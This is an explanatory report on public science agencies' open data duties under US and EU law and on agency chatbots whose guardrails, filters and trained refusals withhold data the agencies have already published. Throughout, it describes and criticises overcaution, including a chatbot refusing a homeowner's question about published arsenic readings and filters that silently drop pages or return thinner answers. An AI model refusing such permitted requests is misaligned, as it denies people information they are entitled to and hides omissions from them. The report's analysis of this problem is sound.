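# Open data duties at public science agencies and AI assistants that withhold information

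## How agencies publish data and how an assistant can hold it back

Public science agencies collect measurements at public expense and publish a large part of them. NASA releases satellite observations of the Earth and the planets. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) releases health figures down to the county level, geological surveys map minerals and groundwater, environment agencies post pollution readings, and statistics offices issue censuses and price indexes. They release much of this under an *open data duty*, a legal or policy obligation on a public body to publish its data for anyone to use, subject to exceptions set out in statute.

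Many of these agencies now also run *agency assistants*, which are chatbots or agents provided to staff or the public and built on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude. These assistants have *guardrails*, which are any mechanisms that limit what an assistant will say or do. Guardrails sometimes keep an assistant from sharing information that the agency has a duty to publish.

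Suppose a geological survey publishes a table of arsenic levels in well water by county. A homeowner asks the survey's chatbot which counties have the highest readings, and it replies that it cannot help with questions about poisons. Anyone comfortable with a spreadsheet could still find the answer on the website in a few minutes, but the survey has, through its chatbot, refused to give a member of the public data it has already published.

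This is a *model-level refusal*: the assistant declines although the underlying data remain available elsewhere. A *source-level restriction* limits access to the dataset itself, so that neither a person nor an assistant can open it freely. The arsenic case is also an *over-refusal*, the refusal of a legitimate request, and hardly anyone would defend it. Harder cases involve *dual-use information*, which serves legitimate work but could also help someone cause serious harm, such as the genome of a dangerous virus. Disputes about these cases tend to be about *uplift*, meaning how much better a person performs a task with an assistant than with other available sources. They also tend to be about the *mosaic effect*, the harm that comes from combining individually harmless pieces of information.

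### Staff tools, public tools and outside chatbots

The CDC's chatbot is a staff tool. The CDC says it was the first federal agency to give all its staff a secure chatbot of this kind, and counts more than 10,000 users and 3 million chats. The agency's centres and programmes can connect their own data and build customised assistants. One team used the chatbot to analyse 4,500 quarterly reports from recipients of a national grant programme. NASA staff use Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude, according to the agency's *2026 Data Repositories Meeting Agenda* (2026).

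When a staff tool refuses a request, the employee loses time but can usually open the file directly, and the public still has the data. A refusal can affect the public once staff rely on the tool to prepare what the agency releases. For example, they might use it to search for records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets anyone request agency records, subject to nine exemptions. The US Geological Survey (USGS) makes a similar distinction in *What is generative artificial intelligence (AI)*, which allows generative AI for finding and analysing data but restricts its use in scientific products intended for public release.

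When an agency runs a public tool, the agency itself is answering the public. America's DataHub (2026) describes one such project, a chatbot that helps people find federal statistical estimates. NASA IMPACT's *Earth Science Data Search · CMR Agent* describes another, built by a NASA data science team to help users find datasets in the agency's Earth science catalogue. It ranks datasets only by how well their catalogue entries match the question, and does not recommend a dataset or judge whether one suits the user's purpose. Few people would object to this, since the agent withholds an opinion but provides the data.

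The best documented public tool is GOV.UK Chat, which comes from outside science and answers questions about British government services. The UK's Government Digital Service runs it and, according to its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), began opening it to all users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026. Public tools like this raise the conflict with open data duties most sharply because their refusals come in the government's name.

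In the remaining arrangement, the agency builds a connector that lets somebody else's chatbot read its data, and runs no assistant itself. Most of these connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created in 2024 for linking AI tools to data sources. The Census Bureau has put such a connector on the code-sharing site GitHub. In FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data*, the bureau's chief innovation officer, Luke Keller, compared the protocol to a "switchboard operator." The Government Publishing Office has released a connector for congressional documents and federal statutes. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Connect your AI assistant to FRED* (October 2026) announced a connector that lets ChatGPT or Claude search the bank's large collection of economic data, read the notes on method, retrieve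 figures and draw graphs.

Agencies have a practical motive for this work. NASA's data staff wrote in ESIP's *ESDIS AI/ML Strategies* (2026) that if people cannot find and use NASA data in such environments, "we cede our role as the authoritative source for Earth science data." But agencies give up control, because users deal with the chatbot's vendor and the vendor's rules on refusal apply. Even if an agency serves every request that reaches its connector, the user may get nothing. The open data duty plainly covers the feed that the agency supplies, but it is much less clear whether the duty applies to what a private company's chatbot then does with the feed.

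### Where an answer can stop

Information can be lost at six or more points between a published table and a user's screen. Different people control these points, and what the user sees depends on where the loss occurs.

| Point of control | Who usually controls it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset | The agency, within the law | A missing or redacted file, or an application form, with or without an assistant |
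| The retrieval index: the searchable copy of documents from which the assistant draws | The team that runs the assistant | A partial answer, or a reply that it found nothing |
| The system prompt: standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's question | The team that runs the assistant; for an outside chatbot, mainly the vendor | A change of subject, a narrow answer or a polite refusal |
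| Trained refusal: a habit of declining that the model acquired in training | The company that trained the model | A refusal in the model's own wording |
| An input or output classifier: a separate check on the question or the draft answer | The agency, the vendor or both | A standard notice in place of an answer |
| Routing to a weaker model | Usually the vendor | An answer, perhaps a thinner one, and not always a notice |

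The British government has published an unusual amount about GOV.UK Chat, which shows how several of these work in practice. The system searches an index for relevant passages, and the model then writes an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. According to the Government Digital Service's October 2025 transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, the website held more than 700,000 pages and the index about 100,000. The service filters out document types likely to contain personal data and, as a secondary aim, content considered unsuitable for a chatbot. The assistant therefore could not retrieve roughly six in seven of the pages that anyone could read on the website. A user who asks about one of those pages probably cannot tell from the reply whether the service filtered it out or it never existed.

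Other checks use simple pattern-matching rules to look for email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers in the question. If they find one, the system rejects the question and tells the user. The card rule matches any unbroken string of 16 digits, so the system would presumably also reject a question that quoted a 16-digit catalogue number, which is a small, ordinary example of over-refusal.

Another check uses a language model to judge whether the question is an attempt at *jailbreaking*, which means tricking the system into giving an inappropriate or harmful response. In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the service reported 508 such attempts during two pilots.

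A second call to the language model then checks the draft answer, according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a technical page from April 2026. The model compares the draft with a numbered list of rules and returns the numbers of any that the draft breaks. The categories include personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The user receives the draft only if it passes. The developers publish how the check works but keep the rules in a private repository, so a citizen who is refused an answer cannot look up the exact rule.

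GOV.UK Chat's system prompt includes an instruction to base answers only on GOV.UK guidance. An agency can also send instructions to a chatbot that it does not run. The connector in NASA's *earthdata-mcp* comes with directions for any model that uses it: find a relevant dataset, check that files exist for the place and time in question, then point the user to the download software. The outside model may not follow these directions well, and its vendor's instructions also apply.

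Agencies have the least control over refusals trained into the model. The Government Digital Service recorded that it used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 without training it further. It hosts the model in its own private cloud account, which protects users' questions but does not change how Anthropic trained the model to respond. If the model declines a topic, the service can reword its instructions, switch models or raise the matter with the vendor, and its contract may or may not give it leverage. An agency can also influence the vendor. In an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that the GOV.UK Chat team had worked with Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute on the guardrails.

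Routing to a weaker model is the hardest of the six for a user to notice, because the user still gets a reply. A classifier flags a request as risky, and the system passes it to a less capable model. (In GOV.UK Chat, "question routing" means sorting greetings, requests for advice and factual questions so that each gets a suitable kind of response.) A vendor can combine the switch to a weaker model with *trusted access*, a scheme that gives vetted users answers that others do not get. Two people could then ask the same question about the same public dataset and receive replies of different quality.

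### Refusals, failed searches and errors

An assistant can fail to provide the right figure even when no guardrail blocks it. FedScoop described a demonstration by Bella Mendoza, a data scientist at the US Department of Commerce. Mendoza asked Claude Sonnet 4 what percentage of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, had short sleep in 2018, according to PLACES, a CDC dataset of local health estimates. Claude searched the web but could not reach the dataset, and reported that it could not find the figure. After Mendoza attached a connector and asked the same question, Claude gave the number at once, with a confidence interval.

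A pilot study by Mendoza and other fellows of a government technology programme found the same pattern on a larger set of questions. In initial tests without connectors, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered 2.1% of questions about PLACES and none about federal spending data. With connectors, accuracy rose to 95% across both datasets. These results give no sign that a guardrail blocked the answers, although a user might well have mistaken a reply given without connectors for a refusal.

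Assistants give wrong answers more often than they refuse to answer, at least on everyday questions. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built 22,066 question-and-answer pairs from GOV.UK and tested eleven models on about a third of them (500 questions for the ChatGPT models). Without worked examples in the prompt, the models declined at most 1.37% of the questions. The Open Data Institute, which led the test, reports that one model wrongly told users they needed a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate.

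A model has little reason to refuse questions about birth certificates, so the low rate does not apply to questions about pathogens or explosives. The rate is consistent with a complaint from the Open Knowledge Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes open data, that language models rarely answer "I don't know". The foundation is testing connectors as a way to control which information a model uses.

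Failed searches, errors and refusals need different fixes. A connector can fix a failed search, and relying more closely on official text may correct an error. Neither helps with a refusal, which persists until somebody changes a rule, a prompt or a model.

### The 2024 guardrail framework for science

Researchers from the University of Alabama in Huntsville and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center took up guardrails for scientific assistants fairly early. In *Challenges in Guardrailing Large Language Models for Science*, Pantha, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2024) argued that general-purpose guardrails do not meet the needs of research. They grouped those needs under trustworthiness, ethics and bias, safety, and legal matters, and colour-coded each need by how much work it would take to adapt existing tools.

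Red marked the items that needed the most development. One was time sensitivity, because a model's knowledge stops at its training date. Another was context, because farming advice that suits a temperate region can ruin crops in a dry one. A third was intellectual property. Attribution and the detection of invented facts needed some refinement. The authors put harmfulness detection in the blue group, which they thought needed minimal modification. They ran no experiments and left validation to future work, so these ratings are their considered opinion.

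This opinion is sound for harmful output as the authors define it, which is toxicity, profanity and maliciousness. An insult is much the same in a chemistry chatbot as anywhere else. The opinion is less convincing for dual-use information, because a general-purpose filter treats words like "arsenic", "anthrax" and "uranium" as warning signs, while staff at a health or geology agency use them every day. The authors raise misuse and cite SciGuard, a system that other researchers designed to sit between users and scientific models and block dangerous requests. They do not ask what such a system should do with information that an agency has already published.

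They also don't mention open data, FOIA or any duty to publish. Their compliance item covers legal, ethical and institutional guidelines, so such duties would fit there, but they devote most of it to finding related research and grant opportunities. The laws they do discuss, on data protection and intellectual property, give an assistant reasons to say less. In fairness, they were writing about research assistants in general, when few agencies had one.

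Some of these researchers have since built such assistants. In a summer-school lecture, Ramasubramanian (2026) counted ten specialised science agents from the NASA team he leads. The safeguards in NASA IMPACT's *Guardrails* closely follow the 2024 division. The team checks factual claims and classifies risks with components built for scientific agents' output. It uses Granite Guardian, an off-the-shelf filter, to screen for harm, bias and jailbreaking across every agent in its catalogue, including agents that only help people find data NASA has published.

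## What open data laws require and what they allow agencies to withhold

Several overlapping rules require NASA to publish the data that those agents search, and most American science agencies are in a similar position. The OPEN Government Data Act governs how agencies catalogue and format their data. FOIA governs what they must release on request. Research funders attach conditions to grants, and NASA has had a further duty since its founding. All of these rules allow some withholding, on grounds that only partly overlap.

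### Three categories of government data

The Open, Public, Electronic and Necessary (OPEN) Government Data Act became law in January 2019. Congress left much of the detail to the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which issued its guidance six years later, on 15 January 2025. That guidance, *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), is better known as memorandum M-25-05. It remained in effect after the change of president five days later, and the Congressional Research Service's *Data.gov* (2026) still describes it as the guidance that the act called for.

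The act defines three categories of data, each narrower than the one before. A *data asset* is any collection of data that belongs together. A *public data asset* is a data asset, or part of one, that the government has released or may release, including anything a person could obtain under FOIA. An *open government data asset* is a public data asset that meets four conditions. A computer can process it without human help. It is, or could be, available in an open format, which works on any system and costs nothing to use. It carries no restrictions that would impede its use, apart from intellectual property rights. It follows an open standard that a standards organisation maintains.

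The geological survey's arsenic table would meet these conditions if the survey posted it as a plain-text spreadsheet that anyone could download and copy. A scanned image of the same table would fail, because software cannot easily read the figures.

The Office of Management and Budget is strict about restrictions, which it says include registration requirements, access fees, usage limits and blocking by location. It wants anyone to be able to access the data at any time without giving identification. Agencies may limit how fast software pulls data from their systems to protect against attacks, but may not use the limit to hinder harmless activities such as archiving. Putting one of these datasets behind a trusted-access scheme would be hard to reconcile with this rule. The office's examples of restrictions do not include a chatbot that declines to discuss the data.

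Every agency must also keep an inventory of its data assets, including those it does not publish. The U.S. Code's *Data inventory and Federal data catalogue* section sets out this duty and gives agencies 90 days to list a new asset. Each entry describes the data, defines the variables, indicates whether FOIA would require release and explains how to request access. Agencies send their inventories to a central catalogue, Data.gov, but most of the files stay on the agencies' own websites. Agencies leave out data held on national security systems, and they may redact an entry if they cite a FOIA exemption. Otherwise, a citizen should be able to learn that a dataset exists even when the agency will not release it.

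The budget office read the act narrowly in two places. Congress had required agencies to "make available" every data asset in an open format, and the office took this to mean available within the agency, not necessarily published. It also limited data assets to structured or semi-structured data, such as tables, image databases and map files. The Congressional Research Service points out that an agency can therefore leave material out of its inventory that FOIA would require it to release. An agency chatbot that answers from web pages, manuals and reports draws mostly on material that the act, on this reading, does not cover.

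### How an agency decides what to publish

Congress requires an agency that is considering withholding a dataset to weigh factors including privacy, security, the costs and benefits of converting the data into a usable form, legal liability, intellectual property, confidential business information and contracts. The agency must also consider a factor that favors release, which is the expectation that agencies will disclose whatever FOIA would make available.

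The Office of Management and Budget turned this list into a two-step test. The agency first decides whether the data are eligible for release, which they are if the law permits release and the agency has already lawfully published them, has a legal duty to publish them, or would hand them over in response to a FOIA request. A FOIA exemption that could apply counts against release only if the agency is prepared to invoke it. If the data are eligible, the agency then weighs the risks of publication against the public interest. The budget office wrote that "in case of doubt, openness should prevail."

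An agency that objects to publishing part of a dataset should remove as little as possible, publish the rest and explain the removal in the inventory. If it makes figures less accurate to protect privacy, for instance by adding random noise, it must tell users, publish the method and give the range of uncertainty for each altered figure. M-25-05 contains no comparable rule for when a filter removes part of a chatbot's answer.

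The statute requires agencies to weigh the mosaic effect as a risk to both privacy and security. The budget office's guidance adds that agencies must look at other public data "in any medium and from any source" before they release anything potentially sensitive. Suppose a health agency plans to publish county figures on a rare disease, without names. In a county with two cases, local news reports might be enough to identify both patients, so the agency would do better to combine that county's figures with those of its neighbours.

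The risk can change over time, and agencies must reassess it before any new release. But an assistant can raise the risk without a new release by making old data easier to combine, and M-25-05 has no procedure for that. One of the main arguments for withholding answers is based on this gap.

Vetted researchers can use some data that are too sensitive to publish. Statistical agencies take applications for confidential data through a single standard process, and successful applicants work on site at one of more than 35 secure centres. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* (2026) says applicants should expect to wait 12 to 24 weeks for a decision, or longer if outside organisations must also approve the application.

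Agencies have a lot of discretion. They judge whether data are structured enough to count as an asset, whether they would release them under FOIA, and whether an open format is worth the expense. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the act nor the guidance requires them to document how they weighed that expense. M-25-05 provides no formal appeal, but someone who disagrees with the outcome can complain to the agency's open data contact, whose details must appear on its website and who must respond within a reasonable time.

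The budget office set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for most of the work, including complete inventories and open formats. Agencies' open data plans were due earlier, by mid-July 2025, but the National Archives' plan is dated August, according to its *Open Data* page.

The rules on removing data are much less detailed than those on publishing it. The Congressional Research Service found that the OPEN Government Data Act covers how agencies add data to the catalogue, but not whether or how they may remove it. An older law, the Paperwork Reduction Act, requires agencies to give the public timely and equitable access to public information, and adequate notice when they end or substantially change a significant information product. Records law protects the official record, but the version on a website may be only a "convenience copy", which the agency can delete as long as it preserves the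 original.

### NASA's founding duty and the rules for funded research

NASA's duty to publish is older and broader. The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 directs the agency to provide for "the widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of information about its activities and their results. The words "practicable" and "appropriate" give NASA some discretion, and the law exempts classified information and anything that another statute authorises or requires NASA to withhold. The duty covers all kinds of information, including reports, images and explanations. Of the American texts, this one comes closest to requiring an agency to inform people as well as supply them with files.

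NASA's science arm works under a more detailed policy, the *Scientific Information Policy for the Science Mission Directorate* (2022), known as SPD-41a, which covers publications, data and software. The news site NASA Watch reprinted the agency's list of requirements for new missions and for grants from the 2023 funding round onwards. Missions must release data as soon as possible. Researchers must make peer-reviewed articles openly available with no embargo, and share their data and software when the article appears or the award ends.

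NASA revised the policy partly in response to 2022 guidance from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office asked every federal research funder to make articles free to read on publication and the underlying data public by default. It allowed limits for legal, privacy, ethical, technical, intellectual property and security reasons.

These rules mostly bind grant recipients. A university team that sequences a virus on a federal grant would normally have to share the sequence or give a reason for withholding it. The rules do not cover what an agency's chatbot later tells the public about that sequence.

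### What people can demand under FOIA

FOIA relies on the public to request records. Requesters need not be American or give a reason, and the agency must release existing records unless it can justify withholding them. After three requests for the same record, the agency must post it online. The table lists the nine exemptions.

| Exemption | What it covers | How it might arise at a science agency |
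|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classified information on defence or foreign policy | Images from a spy satellite |
| 2 | Internal personnel rules and practices | Staff parking rules |
| 3 | Information that another statute exempts | Individual census returns |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | A vaccine maker's production methods |
| 5 | Internal deliberations and legally privileged documents | A draft assessment that scientists are still debating |
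| 6 | Personnel, medical and similar files, where release would clearly be an unwarranted invasion of privacy | A patient's file in a disease study |
| 7 | Law enforcement records, if release would cause one of six listed harms | Possibly, a laboratory's security plan |
| 8 | Reports on the supervision of banks | Rarely, if ever |
| 9 | Geological and geophysical data about wells | An oil company's drilling results |

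Exemption 9 would make little difference to the arsenic table, even if it covered readings from wells, because the survey has already published them. None of the nine exemptions covers dangerous or dual-use information as such, so an agency that fears misuse has to justify withholding under one of them. Courts have sometimes treated a compilation as more sensitive than the scattered public records in it, which gives agencies a further argument in privacy cases.

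For most of FOIA's history, an agency could lawfully withhold any record that fell within an exemption. The FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 added the *foreseeable-harm test*, which lets an agency withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. For example, a draft memo about a lake survey may fall within Exemption 5, but if the survey was published years ago and the agency can't reasonably foresee such harm, it must release the memo. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the other parts it can reasonably separate.

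An agency normally has 20 working days to decide on a request. If it withholds anything, it must give its reasons and mark each deletion with the exemption it relies on. The requester can appeal to the head of the agency, seek mediation and then sue in federal court, where a judge considers the matter afresh and the agency has to prove that the exemption applies.

These rights are strong, but they cover only records. FOIA doesn't require an agency to write an explanation or carry out a new analysis. A homeowner whose question the survey's chatbot refused to answer could use FOIA to demand the arsenic table, but not to make the chatbot discuss it.

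### The explosives maps at Indian Island

The leading case on unclassified but dangerous data is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). The Navy keeps weapons and ammunition on Indian Island, in Puget Sound. It uses data on minimum distances between explosives, and maps of how far hypothetical blasts would reach, to design storage in which one explosion will not set off another. Glen Milner, a local resident, requested this material in 2003 and 2004. The Navy refused, arguing that release would threaten the base and people living nearby.

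The Navy relied on Exemption 2, which covers personnel rules and seems a poor fit for blast maps. But in 1981 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, had stretched the exemption to cover any mainly internal document whose release would significantly risk helping people get around the law. Agencies came to favor this reading, and according to a brief in the case, federal departments cited Exemption 2 more than 72,000 times in 2009 alone. The Forest Service had wrongly used it to withhold the locations of bird nests.

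The Supreme Court rejected the Navy's argument by eight votes to one. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that "personnel" refers to human resources, such as hiring, pay and discipline, and that nobody looking at charts of explosions would describe them that way. The justices did not doubt the danger, but they held that Congress had not enacted the exemption the Navy wanted and that a court could not supply it. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented because he thought the older reading was reasonable and saw no good reason to change it after courts had followed it for 30 years.

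Kagan pointed the government to other ways to withhold the maps. The Navy could classify the material, even after receiving a request for it, which would bring it under Exemption 1. Congress could pass a statute specifically exempting the material, which would bring it under Exemption 3. The Navy could also argue under Exemption 7 that the maps were law enforcement records whose release might endanger somebody's life. Justice Samuel Alito encouraged this last argument in a separate opinion, reasoning that law enforcement includes preventing crime and keeping a site secure. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner* reviews the alternatives for agencies.

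Congress acted on the invitation later that year. It allowed the Department of Defense to withhold certain security information about its critical infrastructure, including data on explosives safety, unless the public interest in disclosure outweighs the case for secrecy.

*Milner* affects open data as well as individual requests, because FOIA largely determines what counts as a public data asset. After the decision, an agency cannot refuse a request just because an official thinks a dataset is dangerous. Someone has to classify the data, find or pass a statute that exempts it, or show one of the listed harms. The test for the public catalogue is looser, because an agency may weigh security considerations in general.

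An agency could therefore keep a worrying but unclassified dataset off Data.gov and still have to give it to the first person who files a request for it. After three requests, it would have to post the data online. The Office of Management and Budget seems to expect few such cases because it assumes that data posing a national security risk would usually not qualify as a public data asset. That assumption seems a little optimistic after *Milner*.

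### The European directive and its replacement

The European Union's Open Data Directive of 2019 governs the re-use of public documents. Once people can lawfully obtain a document, they may use it for any purpose, including a commercial one, and public bodies may impose only proportionate and non-discriminatory conditions. The directive does not create a right of access, so each member state decides under its own access law what stays secret.

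The directive sets stricter rules for high-value datasets, which fall into six categories: geospatial data, earth observation and environment, weather, statistics, companies, and mobility. A 2023 regulation lists the specific datasets, which include much of what weather services and statistics offices produce. Since June 2024, public bodies have had to provide these datasets in machine-readable form and, with limited exceptions, free of charge. They must offer them through an interface that software can query, and often as a bulk download. Member states must also adopt policies that make publicly funded research data open by default.

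The directive excludes documents that national access law protects for reasons of state security, defence, public security, or statistical or commercial confidentiality. It also excludes sensitive information about the protection of critical infrastructure. "Public security" is broader than any exemption in FOIA. A European navy could probably have withheld maps like those of Indian Island on that ground alone, provided its national access law included it.

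A public body that refuses a request for re-use must give its reasons and tell the applicant how to challenge the decision. The applicant must be able to seek review by an impartial body, such as a court or an information authority, whose decisions bind the public body. Research organisations and state-owned companies do not have to follow this procedure.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would merge the directive into the Data Act, an existing regulation on access to data, according to the European Parliament's page *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas each state has to write a directive into its own law. *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* (2026), from the digital rights group EDRi, objects that the merger risks weakening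 safeguards and creates uncertainty before the current framework has had a proper trial.

National governments, who negotiate through the Council of the EU, kept the repeal of the directive in the compromise text they discussed in June 2026. A Council working paper indicates that the directive's rules on redress would carry over. In Parliament, members spent the summer on amendments. *Ανοιχτές άδειες και αποκλειστικές συμφωνίες* (2026), published by the Greek open technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, focuses mainly on the amendments on open licences and exclusive arrangements, which are deals that give one company sole rights to use public data.

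EU member states settled their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council would enter trilogues, the talks where the Council, Parliament and Commission work out a final text. The 2019 directive remains in force until a replacement takes effect.

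### What the texts contain about assistants' answers

Congress and the EU wrote most of these laws before any agency had a chatbot. Those that mention AI treat it as a user of data. The preamble to the Open Data Directive refers to AI as a way of getting value from public information. In M-25-05, the Office of Management and Budget hopes that open data will foster AI innovation, and it lets agencies prioritize datasets used to build or test AI systems. The memo does not discuss what an agency's own assistant should or should not answer.

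M-25-05's definition of *dissemination* might still cover a public chatbot's answers. The term means "government-initiated distribution of information" to anyone outside government, although it is hard to call a reply to somebody's question government-initiated. The definition excludes distribution to federal employees alone, so it doesn't cover an internal tool like the CDC's. Those who want assistants to answer and those who don't mainly disagree about whether a refusal would breach a duty if the definition does cover a public chatbot.

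The Commerce Department, whose bureaus include the Census Bureau and the National Weather Service, addressed AI answers directly in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025), which it published a day after M-25-05. A working group led by Sallie Ann Keller, the Census Bureau's chief scientist, spent about a year on the guidance and sought advice from companies, academics and the public. It covers documentation, data formats, storage and distribution, licensing, and data quality. Commerce wrote it for its own bureaus and offers it to all other data publishers as voluntary guidance.

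The department gives the example of a person asking an AI model for the population of Suitland, Maryland. It wants the model to find the official figure, report it accurately and credit the source, and to prefer official data to less reliable material. These aims address the failed searches and wrong answers seen in Mendoza's tests and the CitizenQuery benchmark. A model that refused to give the figure would also fail to meet these aims, but the department does not set out to solve the problem of refusal, and it is thinking mainly of chatbots run by others.

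The table below sets the legal routes for withholding data beside a refusal by an agency assistant.

| Route | Who may withhold | On what ground | Reasons given | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication through Data.gov | The agency | Privacy, security, intellectual property, contract or liability, including risks from combination, if they outweigh the public interest | An explanation in the public inventory | No formal appeal; a complaint to the open data contact, or a FOIA request |
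| FOIA request | The agency | One of nine exemptions, plus foreseeable harm or a legal ban on disclosure | Written reasons, with the exemption marked at each deletion | The agency head, mediation, then a federal court |
| Application for confidential statistics | The statistical agency | The project fails the standard criteria, for example because it has no statistical purpose | A decision on the application | An appeals process that the statute requires |
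| Federally funded research data | The researcher, within the funder's rules | Legal, privacy, ethical, technical, intellectual property or security limits | Usually a statement in the data management plan | None specific to the public |
| Re-use request under the EU directive | The public body, under national law | State or public security, defence, confidentiality, critical infrastructure and other exclusions | Grounds sent to the applicant | Review by an impartial body with binding powers |
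| Question to an agency assistant | The agency or its vendor | Whatever the prompt, filter or training happens to block | None that these texts require | None in these texts |

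## The case for answering anything the agency has published

None of these laws expressly stops an agency assistant from refusing to discuss data that its agency has published. The simplest remedy would be to require it to answer, and four main arguments support such a rule. Open-government groups developed most of the reasoning in disputes over databases and websites, largely before agencies had chatbots, so applying it to refusals takes some inference.

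### Why an assistant should answer

An agency that publishes a dataset has normally weighed the risks and lawfully decided to release it. If a chatbot then declines to discuss the data, it undoes that decision for the person asking, although no official has given a legal ground for withholding the data. The refusal may come from a vendor's filter, whose designers have probably never seen the dataset. If officials conclude that the data are too dangerous to publish, they can restrict the file itself and defend that choice.

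The closest real dispute is the Ninth Circuit's *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2019). For about a decade, the department's animal inspection service posted records of how it enforced the Animal Welfare Act, after checking them and blacking out personal details. In February 2017 it took them offline. Four animal welfare groups sued, arguing that the service had a legal duty to post the records.

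The facts also show a weakness in the argument. The service took the records down because it had come to doubt its own privacy checks. Publication shows that somebody approved the release, but the approval may have been a mistake. Officials who approved a release before assistants existed could not have considered the uplift an assistant might provide.

A chatbot's refusal also lacks the procedure that surrounds a FOIA denial. An official who denies a request has to name an exemption, explain the decision and face an appeal, while a chatbot can refuse in one sentence and leave the user with no recourse. Scott Nelson, a lawyer at the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, made a similar point in 2021 about agencies' duty to post certain documents online. After winning a case on the subject, he said the ruling would keep that duty from becoming "a toothless tiger that agencies are free to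 ignore." The same reasoning applies to chatbots, because a duty to inform the public means little if nobody can challenge a failure to carry it out.

Refusals may also burden the wrong people. Someone who wants to misuse a dataset and can handle a spreadsheet will open the file, but a homeowner worried about arsenic may not know how. A version of this argument came up in the D.C. Circuit's *Aguiar v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2021). Stephen Aguiar, a federal prisoner, asked the agency for its tracking data on his car and the map images its agents had watched. The agency sent 351 pages of latitudes and longitudes, which Aguiar could not use because he had no internet access or maps. A lawyer the court had appointed to argue his side contended that the agency had to provide the data in a form he could understand, but the court disagreed.

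The argument for this policy is strong for everyday topics, where almost everyone who asks has a good reason. It is weaker if someone with bad intentions is also a beginner, who might fail to use the published file alone but succeed with an assistant's help.

The last argument is that hidden omissions weaken users' trust in an assistant. Users know that something is missing when the assistant plainly refuses, but not when it gives a thinner answer or replies that the search found nothing. Once people learn that an assistant leaves things out silently, they have reason to doubt its complete answers too.

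The Open Knowledge Foundation makes a related complaint that nobody can see what data a model used to reach its conclusion or reproduce the result. Its concern is errors, however, and it wants conventional software to retrieve the figures and a model only to present them. It puts the accuracy of database queries written by commercial models at about 50%, but Mendoza and colleagues achieved 95% with connectors, which suggests that agencies can do much better. Wrong answers also damage trust, so this argument is a stronger case for banning silent gaps than for banning refusals, which hide nothing if the assistant says it will not discuss a dataset and links to the file.

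### Records, queries and explanations

These are reasons for an agency to adopt the rule. Whether the law already requires it is a separate question. FOIA lets a court step in when an agency has improperly withheld an agency record, so an assistant's refusal would have to meet each part of that description for a court to act on it.

The Department of Justice's guide to FOIA defines an agency record as one that the agency has created or obtained and that it controls when the request arrives. The arsenic table qualifies. A chatbot's explanation of the table does not exist until the model writes it, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use FOIA to get an answer.

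The leading case is *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). Sears wanted memos in which the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board explained decisions on whether to bring cases. Some memos referred to "the circumstances of the case" without describing them, and a lower court ordered the agency to supply the missing explanation. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that part of the order. It held that FOIA covers documents that an agency must prepare or has chosen to create, and does not compel it to write new ones. The justices accepted that some released opinions would be hard to follow, since FOIA does not guarantee that the public can understand every one.

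Agencies have put the same principle into their own rules. The Department of Agriculture's regulation, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, does not require its offices to carry out research, analyse data or answer written questions in response to a FOIA request. FOIA therefore does not entitle a homeowner to a reply when they ask whether their well water is safe to drink.

The position is different if the homeowner asks which counties have the highest readings, because software can answer that by sorting the table. The key ruling is the Ninth Circuit's *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Justice* (2021). The center, a news organisation, asked the federal firearms bureau how many of the guns it had traced each year since 2006 had once belonged to law enforcement. The bureau's database held details of more than 6.8 million traces, with codes that marked guns traced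 to police forces and other government bodies. The bureau refused, partly because it thought running the search would create a new record.

The court rejected this reasoning. It compared a database query to looking through a filing cabinet, and held that the result is an existing record as long as the database already contains the information and the data fields, even if nobody at the agency has seen that particular list before. The judges wrote that treating every search as the creation of a new record "may well render FOIA a nullity in the digital age."

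Two groups had pressed for this outcome. The EFF, a digital rights organisation, warned that the trial court's contrary ruling could have kept people from obtaining digital data. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2020), which represented media organisations and data journalists, argued that an agency with a database already possesses every arrangement of the data that the database can produce. Both positions come close to the view that an assistant should answer questions about published data, but the groups were defending a right to obtain query results rather than to discuss them.

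The ruling has limits. The judges sent the case back because they could not tell whether a reasonable search of the bureau's database would produce the totals or whether staff would have to do "more significant human analysis". They also noted that an agency has no duty simply to answer questions. The decision binds courts only in the western states, although the judges cited similar rulings from elsewhere. In a later, related case in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, the American Civil Liberties Union wanted the immigration enforcement agency to replace exempt identification numbers with meaningless codes, so that the group could follow each person's case across several spreadsheets without learning who anyone was. The trial court had said this would create new records, but the appeals court found that the agency was not entitled to win on that basis.

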